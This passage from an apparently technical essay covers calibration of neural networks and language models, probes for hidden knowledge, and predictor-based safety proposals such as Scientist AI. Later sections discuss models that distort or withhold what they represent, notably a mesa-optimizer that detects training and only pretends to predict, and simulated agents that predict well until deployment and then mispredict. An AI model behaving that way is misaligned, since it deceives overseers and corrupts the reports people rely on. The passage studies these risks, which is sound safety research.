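Removing the miscalibration may remove very little of the excess loss. Suppose half of the inputs that receive the report 0.8 have a true probability of 1.0 and the other half 0.4. Of the inputs that receive 0.2, half have a true probability of 0.0 and the other half 0.6. The event frequencies are still 0.7 and 0.3, so the calibration measures don't change. But the reports are off by 0.2 on half of the inputs and by 0.4 on the other half, so the excess squared loss is (0.04 + 0.16)/2 = 0.10.

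Recalibrating the reports to 0.7 and 0.3 removes only 0.01 of this. The other 0.09 remains because the network gives the same report to inputs with different true probabilities, so every recalibrated report is still off by 0.3. In general,

excess loss = miscalibration + lost detail.

Miscalibration is the average divergence between each report and the event frequency among inputs that receive that report. Lost detail is the average divergence between that frequency and p(x). This split holds for every strictly proper loss. Its values in the example follow.

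| | Squared loss | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.12 | 0.337 |
| Lost detail | 0.09 | 0.274 |
| Miscalibration | 0.01 | 0.028 |
| Total expected loss | 0.22 | 0.639 |

Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, call the lost detail "grouping loss" and the entropy "irreducible loss". They also split the miscalibration into the adjustment loss, which arises when the average report differs from the overall frequency of the event, and the miscalibration that remains after correcting that difference. They show that this split works for the squared loss and the log loss. The two-report network has no adjustment loss, because its average report and the frequency of the event are both 0.5.

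Meteorologists use an older split, which separates a forecast's reliability (its calibration) from its resolution (how much the event frequency varies between reports). *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended it from yes-or-no events to any finite number of outcomes. For the two-report network, always reporting 0.5 would give a squared loss of 0.25. Resolution subtracts 0.04, because the frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3 each differ from 0.5 by 0.2, and miscalibration adds 0.01. The total is again 0.22.

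Using only reports and outcomes, we can estimate all three numbers in the meteorologists' split, but we can't separate the lost detail from the entropy. We can estimate only their sum, which is 0.21 here. The same data would arise if every input that received 0.8 had a true probability of exactly 0.7 and every input that received 0.2 had one of exactly 0.3. The excess loss would then be 0.01 instead of 0.10, and recalibration would make every report correct. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the inputs.

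### Calibration within groups

An auditor who sees the input as well as the report can detect some of the lost detail. If the auditor can distinguish inputs with true probabilities of 1.0 and 0.6 from the others, it can give them a weight of +1 and the others −1. The average of weight × (y − f(x)) is then 0.3, ten times the smooth calibration error. Raising the reports with weight +1 by 0.3, lowering the others by 0.3, and clipping the results to between 0 and 1 changes the reports for inputs with true probabilities of 1.0, 0.4, 0.0 and 0.6 to 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The excess squared loss falls from 0.10 to 0.005.

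A predictor is multicalibrated if no auditor from a chosen class scores above some small γ. If the auditors can pick out a group of inputs, such as medical questions, the average report within that group must be close to the frequency of the event there. The difference can be as large as γ/w for a group that makes up a fraction w of all inputs, so the guarantee is weaker for smaller groups.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that minimizing squared loss over networks with n nodes usually gives multicalibration when the auditors are all networks with k nodes. For any α > 0 and all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, if a network's population loss is within ε of the lowest that n nodes can achieve, then no auditor's score exceeds √(α + ε). The network's reports can still be far from p(x).

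The proof uses the correction from the example. An auditor with score β gives a correction that lowers the loss by at least β², and a network with n + k + 2 nodes can compute the corrected report. So if β² is larger than α + ε, the lowest loss must fall by more than α between size n and size n + k + 2. The lowest squared loss starts at 1 or less and can't go below zero, so as the size grows in steps of k + 2 nodes, at most 1/α steps can each lower it by more than α. There are k + 2 possible starting sizes, which gives the bound on the number of exceptions.

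The theorem allows many exceptions. With k = 100 and α = 0.01, there can be up to 10,200 exceptional sizes, and the theorem gives γ = 0.1 for an exact minimizer at any other size. This guarantees nothing for a group that makes up a tenth of the inputs, because γ/w is 1. Lowering γ to 0.01 raises the number of possible exceptions to about a million. The multicalibration paper also shows that a small penalty on size removes the exceptions, in the same way that a complexity penalty guarantees calibration. It proves that the number of exceptions does grow in proportion to k/α for another kind of model, functions that depend on only a few of their input's coordinates. Improving the theorem would therefore require using another property of neural networks.

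The theorem extends to the log loss, but it doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent. It also doesn't guarantee calibration for groups that small networks can't identify from the input. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that minimizing loss automatically makes networks fair to every group. In 2023 they knew of no experiment that had measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets.

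### Image classifiers

Measurements of ordinary calibration have differed between generations of networks. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Chuan Guo and colleagues found that the image classifiers of the time were poorly calibrated, although developers trained them on a proper loss. Miscalibration worsened even as classification errors fell, as in Soudry and colleagues' long CIFAR-10 run. Temperature scaling, fitted on held-out data, was often the most effective remedy Guo and colleagues tried. This shows that a simple adjustment could still reduce the networks' population loss.

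Matthias Minderer and colleagues studied newer model families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), and Błasiok and colleagues cite their work as evidence that modern image classifiers can be surprisingly well calibrated. Minderer's group compared networks before and after adjusting the temperature, because a general tendency to be too confident or too cautious can hide other differences between them. Neither a network's age nor its use of a proper loss is enough to predict how well calibrated it will be.

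Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, proposed an explanation that fits both generations. They split the calibration error on new data into the calibration error on the training set and the additional error beyond that. In their experiments, deep networks were typically calibrated on their training sets, and the additional error was no larger than the difference between test and training classification error rates. This pattern was observed, not proven, but it explains why more data tends to help.

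The CIFAR-10 run shows that such a bound can do little to limit the log loss. At epoch 4,000, Carrell's regularity would limit the further calibration error to about 0.09, but the validation loss had already more than doubled. Reporting 0.999999 when the frequency is 0.91 is an error of only 0.09 in probability, but the log loss penalizes it heavily. A low ECE therefore doesn't show that extreme reports are safe to use.

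### Base language models

A base language model has had only its initial training, in which it predicts the next token under the log loss. Such models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where a single token gives the whole answer. Free-form answers are harder to test because the model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so the probability of one sentence isn't the probability of the answer it expresses.

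To get around this, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. The share of responses in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. If 40 of the 50 responses say in some form that the capital of France is Paris, the confidence is 0.8. If the model is calibrated, the most common answer is right on 80 percent of the questions where the confidence is 0.8.

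They ran over 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets, two of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Every prompt contained five worked examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, answer in a sentence, or reason step by step first.

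Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, although they got more answers wrong. This fits the split of the excess loss, since a small model can lose a lot of detail and still be calibrated.

The measurement has limited resolution. A share estimated from 50 samples has a standard error of up to 0.07. Nakkiran and colleagues also smoothed their calibration measure over a width of 0.05, so a score of 0.02 guarantees only that the distance to a perfectly calibrated predictor is at most 0.07. The test covers only the most common answer, so it doesn't show whether the model gives each less common answer the right probability.

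To explain the result, Nakkiran and colleagues extend the link between calibration and post-processing to whole answers. If a model's top answer is right on only 70 percent of the questions where its semantic confidence is 0.8, the model could lower its log loss on those questions by reducing the probability of every phrasing of that answer. They prove that a model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers the loss.

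The rest of their explanation is partly conjecture. A language model writes one token at a time, so it would have to begin this adjustment with the first token, before it has written an answer. To do that, it needs an early estimate of how likely it is to end up with its top answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the adjustment is simple to compute if the model has such an estimate at each step. They assume that base models have already learned any adjustment that is easy to learn.

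This implies that a model should be well calibrated when it can predict its own answers, but may not be when it can't. Step-by-step reasoning is the natural test, because the model often can't tell what its answer will be until it has worked through the steps. On mathematics problems, base models that were calibrated when answering directly became underconfident when they reasoned first. Their most common answer was almost always right, but its lead over the other answers was small. For example, if the correct answer appears in 30 of 50 samples, the model's confidence is 0.6, even though its most common answer to such questions is right nearly every time.

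Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the explanation more directly on five Qwen2.5 base models. For each model and response style, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. The test doesn't require correct answers, so it could be used to predict poor calibration before anyone has labeled data. But it covered only 15 combinations of model and response style on one set of grade-school problems, and most of the poorly calibrated cases involved step-by-step reasoning, so some other effect of reasoning might explain the correlation.

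Nakkiran and colleagues' theory applies only to questions that resemble the training data. They expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the usual answer in human text is often false.

### After post-training

Most people use models that have had post-training, which is further training to make them helpful in conversation. Post-training often includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model predicts the tokens of example answers under the log loss. Other parts use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. Neither RLHF nor DPO minimizes a proper loss on the answers.

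Rewarding a model for correct answers encourages overconfidence. Suppose one answer has a 70 percent chance of being right and another 30 percent, and the model earns 1 for a right answer. If it gives the first answer with probability a, its expected reward is 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a), which is highest at a = 1. Expected log loss, by contrast, is lowest at a = 0.7. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly notes that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is never worse than abstaining.

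Many of the post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. The most informative comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a version trained with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. Because these versions share an origin, the comparison isolates the effect of DPO better than comparing unrelated models would, but it is a single case.

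*BaseCal* (2026) also found, in free-form question answering, that post-trained models were consistently worse calibrated than their base versions in all three model families it tested. It compared versions of one family, Olmo2, and found that diverse post-training methods all harmed calibration. Its remedy is to have the base model score the post-trained model's answers and use that score as the confidence. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also uses base models to correct their post-trained versions, in three other pairs of models with up to 27 billion parameters.

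Supervised fine-tuning can change calibration even though it uses a proper loss, because it trains the model to match the distribution of the example answers. If those answers are nearly always confident and correct, a confident report scores best under the log loss, including on questions the model can't answer.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviews another source of error. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in 2026 that instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when the same answer came from the user. A calibration test in one format may therefore not apply to reports in the other.

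The size of the problem across all post-trained models is less clear than its direction. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) tests ways to restore calibration on four models trained with RLHF or DPO, but those models were selected partly because they were notably miscalibrated, so they can't show how common the problem is. The Nakkiran tests used only openly available models, so they don't directly cover the largest commercial systems. Still, the evidence is strong enough that a developer can't assume a chat model is well calibrated just because its base model is.

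### A held-out test

For a network that reports the probability of a yes-or-no event, a test based on the post-processing theorem has five steps.

1. Decide what counts as the outcome, and draw cases from the distribution in which people will use the network, in the same format. Exclude any case used to train the network or to choose when to stop training.

2. Record the final network's report and the outcome for each case, and split the cases at random into two halves.

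3. On the first half, find the smooth correction of the reports that lowers the squared loss most, and the auditor's weight function with the highest score. For a network trained on the log loss, do the same with the logits.

4. Apply both to the second half without changing them. Since they were chosen on other data, a gain that persists is evidence of real miscalibration.

5. Repeat the test within groups that matter, and train a second model to predict y − f(x) from the input and the report. If its predictions correlate with the errors on new cases, the network is missing detail that it could have used.

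An auditor can detect clear miscalibration with relatively few cases. For the two-report network, the auditor's score of 0.03 is four standard errors above zero with about 340 cases in the second half. The gain of 0.01 in squared loss needs about 1,350 cases to reach the same threshold. Showing that calibration is good takes more cases. Measuring just the network's average error, y − f(x), to within 0.01 at two standard errors takes about 9,000. The auditor's search is still much easier than the search for p(x), because it involves only functions of a single number. Failing to find a gain is therefore fairly good evidence of calibration.

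A network can pass the first four steps and still have large errors. For example, a network that always reports the event's overall frequency is perfectly calibrated. The fifth step can reveal lost detail, but only if the second model can find it. Errors on rare inputs can also go undetected, as they do in the average excess loss.

Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that the reports will be calibrated on a new mixture of inputs. Suppose the developers correct the two-report network so that it reports 0.7 for an even mixture of inputs with true probabilities of 1.0 and 0.4. It passes the test because the event happens 70 percent of the time. If nine in ten of the users' inputs that receive this report have a true probability of 0.4, the event happens only 46 percent of the time, although no input's true probability has changed.

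## Whether a trained network has a reason to report what it believes

Calibration tests compare a network's reports only with outcomes, so a network could pass them all while its hidden states contain information that its reports leave out.

A human expert can have a motive to report what she believes. Savage's geologist wants a good score, and under a strictly proper loss she gets the best expected score by reporting her own probability. A network may have no motives, so training would have to link its beliefs and reports in some other way. Even for a human, though, wanting a good score gives little protection against misreporting.

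### A forecaster who wants a good score

Under the squared loss, a forecaster who believes p and reports q adds (q − p)² to her expected loss. Suppose she also gains k·q from another source, for example because a client rewards optimistic forecasts. She then minimizes

(q − p)² − k·q.

The derivative, 2(q − p) − k, is zero at q = p + k/2. Her best report is therefore k/2 above her belief, which raises her expected loss by k²/4. With k = 0.1, a forecaster who believes 0.70 reports 0.75. Her expected loss rises by 0.0025, while the client pays her an extra 0.005.

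No side reward is too small to cause some misreporting, because the expected loss is almost flat near the truth.

The choice of loss affects how far a side reward moves the report q from the belief p. For a proper loss with weight function w, the slope of the expected loss is (q − p)·w(q), so a small side reward of k per unit of q shifts the report by about k/w(p). Under the log loss this shift is k·p(1 − p), which is tiny for events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. Suppose an engineer believes that a failure has a probability of 0.01, and her employer rewards low forecasts with k = −0.1. Under the squared loss her best report is 0, which hides the risk completely and raises her expected loss by only 0.0001. Under the log loss her best report is about 0.009.

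Making the squared loss count ten times as much also helps, because the same side reward then moves the report by a tenth as much. But this assumes that the forecaster cares only about her average payment, and Savage worried that people don't. *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) analyzes a forecaster who would give up some expected payment for a more predictable one. For a yes-or-no event, she always reports a probability between her belief and 50 percent, because a report near 50 percent pays about the same whether or not the event happens.

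They give a formula for a forecaster whose risk aversion, α, doesn't depend on her wealth, and whose payment changes by b for each nat of log score:

odds of the report = (odds of the belief)^(1/(1 + αb)).

When αb = 1, the risk-averse forecaster reports the square root of the odds she believes. If she believes 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, she reports odds of 3 to 1, or 0.75, and if she believes 0.99, she reports 0.91. Raising b reduces the distortion from side rewards but worsens the distortion from risk aversion.

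With more than two outcomes, the reports don't always move toward equal probabilities. In one of Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller's examples, a forecaster who believes (0.30, 0.05, 0.65) reports about (0.35, 0.14, 0.51), so the first probability rises past one third. The probabilities keep their order, but the ratios between them move closer to 1. They prove that a firm that takes such reports at face value can choose a project when the forecaster is less optimistic about it and reject it when she is more optimistic.

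### Honest reports from little effort

A forecaster can also report exactly what she believes and still be far from the truth, because learning more takes effort. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) models this with a biased coin. The forecaster gives a probability that the coin will land heads tomorrow. She starts out considering every bias equally likely, and today she can flip the coin as often as she likes at a cost of c per flip.

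After n flips, the expected excess squared loss of her honest report is about p(1 − p)/n. One more flip reduces this by about p(1 − p)/n², so she stops when that reduction falls to c, the penalty for each flip. For a nearly fair coin and c = 0.0001, she stops after about 50 flips, when her belief is typically off by 0.07. Halving that error would take four times as many flips, which she would make only if c were one-sixteenth as large. Her error therefore scales with the fourth root of c.

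Neyman and colleagues prove that for a broad class of proper rules and small c,

mean error ≈ 0.95 · c^(1/4) · average over p of (p(1 − p)/w(p))^(1/4).

Comparing rules fairly requires putting them on the same scale. If each rule gives a perfect forecaster an average score of 1 and gives a report of one half a score of 0, the last factor is 0.260 for the log rule and 0.279 for the squared one, so the error is about 7 percent smaller under the log rule. Neyman and colleagues also find the one proper rule that minimizes the error. All of these rules make honesty optimal, but they lead the forecaster to do different amounts of work.

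A network normally does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it can't save computation this way. A model that reasons in writing before it answers is closer to the coin-flipping forecaster, especially if its developers penalize long reasoning during training.

### Training without a motive

Gradient descent is risk-neutral because it lowers an average in which a unit of loss counts the same on every example. Developers can undo this by changing the loss. For example, if they cap the log loss on any single example at 5 nats to keep training steady, the loss is no longer proper. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the honest report then has an expected loss of 0.056, while a report of 0 has an expected loss of 0.050.

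Training a network to lower its loss may not make it want a low loss. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning, similarly, doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants reward. In Turner's example, a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as recognizing trash and grabbing it. A press would strengthen a plan to get the button pressed only if that plan had contributed to the robot's behavior.

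Turner argues that training need not produce agents that pursue reward, even though it selects for high reward. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness, yet it produced people who mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets its reward exactly when it reaches the only red object in the room, training favors seeking red objects as much as seeking reward.

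Turner extends the argument to loss signals only briefly, saying that they too reshape a network's computations. A later note limits the essay to model-free policy gradients, a family of reinforcement learning methods that includes PPO. Turner also expects that some agents will care about reward to a lesser degree, as some people do. The essay shows that we can't assume a network trained with a proper loss wants to score well and therefore reports honestly, but it doesn't prove that such a network has no interest in its loss.

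In a 2023 *FAQ*, the pseudonymous writer porby makes a more specific argument about next-token prediction. Porby distinguishes a network that wants to predict well from one that just computes good predictions. The first would sometimes make a worse prediction now to make later ones easier.

Suppose half of the training texts begin with word A and half with word B. After A, the next word is always the same. After B, it is one of two equally likely words. If a network reports 0.9 for A instead of 0.5, this does not steer training toward the easier text, because the training text supplies the actual first word, which is B half the time. The false report raises the average loss on the first word by 0.51 nats and does not lower the loss on the second, so gradient descent pushes the report back to 0.5.

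If the network instead chose the first word of the text itself, and training rewarded the number of correct predictions in the whole text, always choosing A would increase its reward. porby makes this contrast between the usual prediction loss and reinforcement learning. Because of this difference, the argument applies better to base models than to models whose post-training includes reinforcement learning.

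porby goes further and argues that broad prediction training tends to produce what the FAQ calls "goal agnostic" systems, which have no fixed preferences about the world outside their own outputs. Consider a network that learns to predict both a chess player and a player of antichess, a variant in which players win by losing their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces leaks into an ordinary chess game, the prediction gets worse and training weakens the leak. The preference survives only where the input calls for it. With millions of different writers and programs to predict, few preferences could help on every input, so a general one would raise the loss somewhere.

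If this is right, the network also has no incentive to hide what its hidden states represent, as long as training never acts directly on them. Proposals for an AI that only predicts, such as the Scientist AI, depend on a similar claim. The network's outputs can still be deceptive, since a good predictor of a liar's next sentence will produce lies. porby also accepts that the argument fails for narrow training data. A network that perfectly predicted one particular person would act as if it had that person's preferences.

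### Networks with other aims

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, and argued that this objective need not match the one used in training. Such a network might reach a low loss because predicting well serves some other aim.

porby discusses this possibility for predictors in an earlier essay, *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*. The prediction loss grades every token, so it imposes far more constraints than a reward that arrives only at the end of a task. This leaves few aims that fit the training data. But the constraints apply only to inputs that resemble that data. In principle, a learned optimizer could give excellent predictions on such inputs and pursue its own aim on others.

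In the FAQ's scenario for how this might happen, an all-purpose optimizer first emerges as a good way of predicting text and comes to handle a large share of the predictions. It then becomes capable enough to recognize that it is in training, and switches from predicting to pretending to predict before gradient descent can correct it. porby strongly doubts that such an optimizer would emerge, that the switch could be that fast, or that the network would predict as well after taking on the extra task of pretending. These doubts are about how gradient descent behaves and don't follow from the properness of the loss. porby says they need to be tested by experiment.

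The earlier calculation about side rewards shows how far a network with its own aims could distort its reports, even on ordinary inputs. If its excess squared loss is 0.0004, it could have shifted every report by 0.02 in a direction that serves those aims. A calibration test with 10,000 cases would probably detect a uniform shift of that size, but it would miss a larger shift that occurs only on inputs outside the test.

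### When leaving information out raises the loss

The loss depends on the network's internal states only through its reports, so information in those states affects the loss only if using that information would improve a report.

Suppose a feature inside the network separates two equally common kinds of input, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, but the network reports 0.7 for both. The reports are calibrated, but ignoring the feature adds 0.04 to the average squared loss, or about 0.10 nats to the average log loss. Training on log loss pushes the logit up by 0.2 on average for the first kind of input and down by 0.2 for the second. If the feature is in the last layer, these pushes change its weight, so the network can't be at a stationary point while it ignores the feature.

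That guarantee doesn't cover earlier layers. An earlier layer can compute something useful that later layers discard, and gradient descent may fail to find the change that would carry it forward. Training pressure is also weak on rare inputs.

A network can leave some information out of its report without worsening its score, because the information doesn't bear on the outcome being predicted. After "The capital of France", the next word is usually "is". A hidden state at this point may already represent Paris, because the network can use earlier hidden states when it predicts later words. The report still correctly gives "Paris" almost no probability of being the next word.

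On questions of truth, a network can even lower its loss by leaving information out of its report. In the earlier example of the penny dropped from the Empire State Building, a network that represents the physics correctly would raise its expected loss by about 2.1 nats if it reported 0.01 for "kill" instead of 0.6. It may still need the physics to predict textbooks and exam answers. So a network with a lower loss can both represent the facts more accurately and report a popular misconception more faithfully.

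A language model's expressions of doubt may not match its probabilities. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) studied a model trained on classical Chinese. In a test of 92 items, the model's perplexity, the exponential of its average log loss per token, was 2.39 times as high on fabricated historical events as on real ones, so its probabilities distinguished the two. But it used more expressions of uncertainty on questions it could answer than on questions it couldn't, because such expressions are a rhetorical convention in classical texts. The paper describes the perplexity difference as internal knowledge, although perplexity is computed from the probabilities the model reports. The model therefore did report the difference, in its probabilities rather than its sentences.

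### Experiments on hidden knowledge

Researchers use probes, usually linear classifiers fitted to a network's hidden states, to look for information the network does not report. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues fitted probes at the tokens where a model states its answer, and reported that models sometimes encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one. They also used a probe to choose the best of 30 generated answers.

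A probe that detects errors might only be detecting that the model is unsure, even if the right answer isn't anywhere in the network. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how well a model ranks many answers to the same question. It defines the model's knowledge of a fact as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its internal states ranks the answers better than any score based on its output probabilities.

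The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product manufacturers, record labels and book authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the true answer if it was missing. Another language model judged which answers were correct. The internal score came from a linear probe. The three output scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

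The probe ranked the answers better than every output score did, for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. The best output score was always the probability of "True", so the models were better at recognizing a correct answer than at producing one.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. When asked to verify answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score of 0.98. The probe ranked both correct answers above all four incorrect ones. In about 9 percent of the study's questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

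Choosing among the sampled answers with the probe gave a smaller practical gain, raising accuracy from 21.2 percent for the models' usual answers to 23.7 percent. Accuracy was 32.0 percent when the true answer was always among the candidates. The comparison with the output scores also favors the probe somewhat, because Gekhman and colleagues fitted it to labeled answers, while those scores had no such training.

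Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ask how much of a language model's hidden knowledge is already in its output probabilities. They gave models logical premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked them to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others each differed from a valid conclusion by a single edit, such as a negation or two swapped names.

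Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES every time, so it was right exactly half the time. A linear probe on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.96, meaning the probe scored a random valid conclusion higher than a random invalid one 96 percent of the time. Taken alone, these two results look like concealed knowledge.

But the difference between the model's logits for YES and NO separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, without any probe. The model gave valid conclusions a higher probability of YES, but it gave every conclusion a probability above one half. Villuri and colleagues raised the threshold for YES to a logit difference of about 2.9, or a probability of about 0.95. Changing only this threshold, which they chose using logical structures not in the test, raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent.

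Subtracting a constant from the logit is one of the simplest post-processing corrections that Błasiok and colleagues consider. Most of what looked like hidden knowledge was therefore ordinary miscalibration, and a calibration test on held-out data would have detected it without access to the hidden states. Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect as moving the threshold. Accuracy rose to 81.4 percent, and the average logit difference fell from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero. The ranking of the conclusions mostly stayed the same.

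Larger models left less for the probe to add:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the logit difference | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The remaining gap between the probe and the model's answers is small but real. On the 82 conclusions that the 4B model got wrong, a probe fitted to other logical structures was right 63 percent of the time. Villuri and colleagues use a general fact about proper losses to explain why the probe can do better. The network computes the logit difference from its final hidden state and the answer from the logit difference, and each step can lose information but not add any. Under any proper loss, the best possible prediction from the hidden state is therefore at least as good as the best from the logit difference, which is at least as good as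 the best from the answer.

The last step can fail in other ways. When the 8B model could answer freely, it was right only 84.8 percent of the time, because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO. When arbitrary labels such as A and B replaced YES and NO, the 4B model's logits sometimes ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

The 0.6B base model also had the bias toward YES, so preference training didn't cause it. The bias may have survived training because questions in this format are rare inputs.

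The threshold explanation doesn't apply to the Gekhman results, because adding a constant to every answer's score can't affect a measure based on ranking answers to one question. Villuri and colleagues raise a different concern about experiments in which models write their own answers. In their tests of this kind, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as hidden states did. But those models often failed by writing fragments, and such clues are probably weaker for Gekhman's candidates, which were short names.

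Hidden states can contain more information than the logits in other tasks too. In a second test, the model read a list of moves on a grid and judged whether a stated final position was correct. For paths of two or three moves, the 0.6B model's logits had an AUC of 0.59 and the probe had an AUC of 0.70, a larger gap than in the logic test. For longer paths, both were close to chance, so the probe found little that the model could have reported. All of the tasks were synthetic and no model was larger than 8 billion parameters, so the shrinking gap in the logic test is weak evidence about the largest current systems.

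### From decodable information to belief

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Suppose the input is a long number and a probe reads from the hidden state whether the number is even. The hidden state may store just the last digit, from which the probe works out evenness, and the network may never compute evenness at all. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats this as an established limit of probing, which measures what information is available in a representation but not whether that information has any causal role.

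A probe can also track something correlated with truth, such as plausibility. In the logic test, a probe without access to the premises reached an AUC of 0.82 (the full probe reached 0.96), because negated sentences often sound less plausible whatever the premises are. When the false conclusion used the same words in swapped roles, the probe without premises fell to 0.59, while the full probe stayed at 0.92. So the full probe detected whether the conclusion followed from the premises, but much of its overall success came from plausibility.

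In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann tested two early methods for reading beliefs from a language model's hidden states and found that both failed to generalize in very basic ways. They also argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs. They rejected several general arguments that models have no beliefs and treated the question as an empirical one.

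Finding separate signals for belief and speech doesn't settle the question either. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) fitted one set of probes to whether a mathematics problem is solvable and another to what the model outputs about its solvability. Both sets predicted their targets well above chance in every model, and their directions in the hidden states had low similarity. The paper concludes that the model represents the two separately, but nearly perpendicular directions can still carry correlated information, and the solvability probe might be detecting a feature of the problem that the model doesn't use.

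Stronger evidence comes from changing the internal state and seeing whether the output changes too. In 2023, Li and colleagues located attention heads related to truthfulness and intervened on them. If altering a state changes the model's answers to many related questions as a change of belief would, calling the state a belief explains something that decoding alone doesn't. Villuri and colleagues note that they did not intervene on the threshold they identified.

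Even a state with the right causal role might not provide a probability to compare with the report. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked every answer correctly, yet its highest score, for a correct answer, was only 0.465. Fitting a probe to more labeled answers under a proper loss could recalibrate it. Its output would then estimate how often answers with a given hidden state are correct, but the network might represent the same answer as far more or less likely than that.

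## Safety arguments that rely on a predictor being near the minimum

Some proposals for safe AI rely on the claim that a predictor whose reports are accurate enough has no way to cause harm. These proposals don't depend on finding out what the network believes. For a real network, the argument depends on how close training gets to the minimum and on which questions still have errors.

### Safe at the optimum

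Evan Hubinger calls a loss function "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that performs optimally on it is aligned with our goals. Lukas Finnveden argues in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* that many prediction tasks meet this definition. A model that answers every science question correctly can't use its answers against us, because changing any answer would make it wrong.

A predictor with even a small excess loss can be completely wrong on rare inputs, and those may be the inputs where a false report does the most harm. Finnveden says it is really hard to tell whether a model is optimal, because a predictor with aims of its own could do well on all the training and validation data and mispredict only after deployment. Hubinger's definition also depends on which models are available. In the forum exchange *Is “outer alignment” meant to be applicable in the general case?*,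 he says he used the class of all functions, which he calls "obviously too large". His definition therefore assumes exact optimality and an unrestricted class of models, as does the theorem about strictly proper losses.

People also disagree about what "optimal" means. Finnveden takes it to mean the best performance on every question the model is actually given. It could instead mean the result of updating a universal prior on the training data. Such a prior gives some weight to every computer program that could have produced the data, and more weight to shorter programs. Finnveden rejects this definition because of an older worry about universal priors. Some of the programs might simulate agents who predict the training data correctly so that their program keeps its weight, and who later make false predictions for their own ends.

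In the comments on *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, one reader points out that this problem comes from learning from finite data, since it disappears with infinite data. Another replies that Finnveden's version reduces the whole difficulty to predicting the future, because anyone who could predict what a model will do after deployment could penalize it during training for its later betrayals.

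### The Scientist AI predictor

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues try to cover predictors that fall short of the optimum with a safety argument. They analyze Scientist AI, a design from *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They set out requirements for a system but do not build one. The nonprofit LawZero announced the 2026 paper as a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

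The central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor returns 0.05 for the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. In the training data, measurements, outputs of executed code and proven theorems count as facts, and everything else is recorded as a claim made by a particular source.

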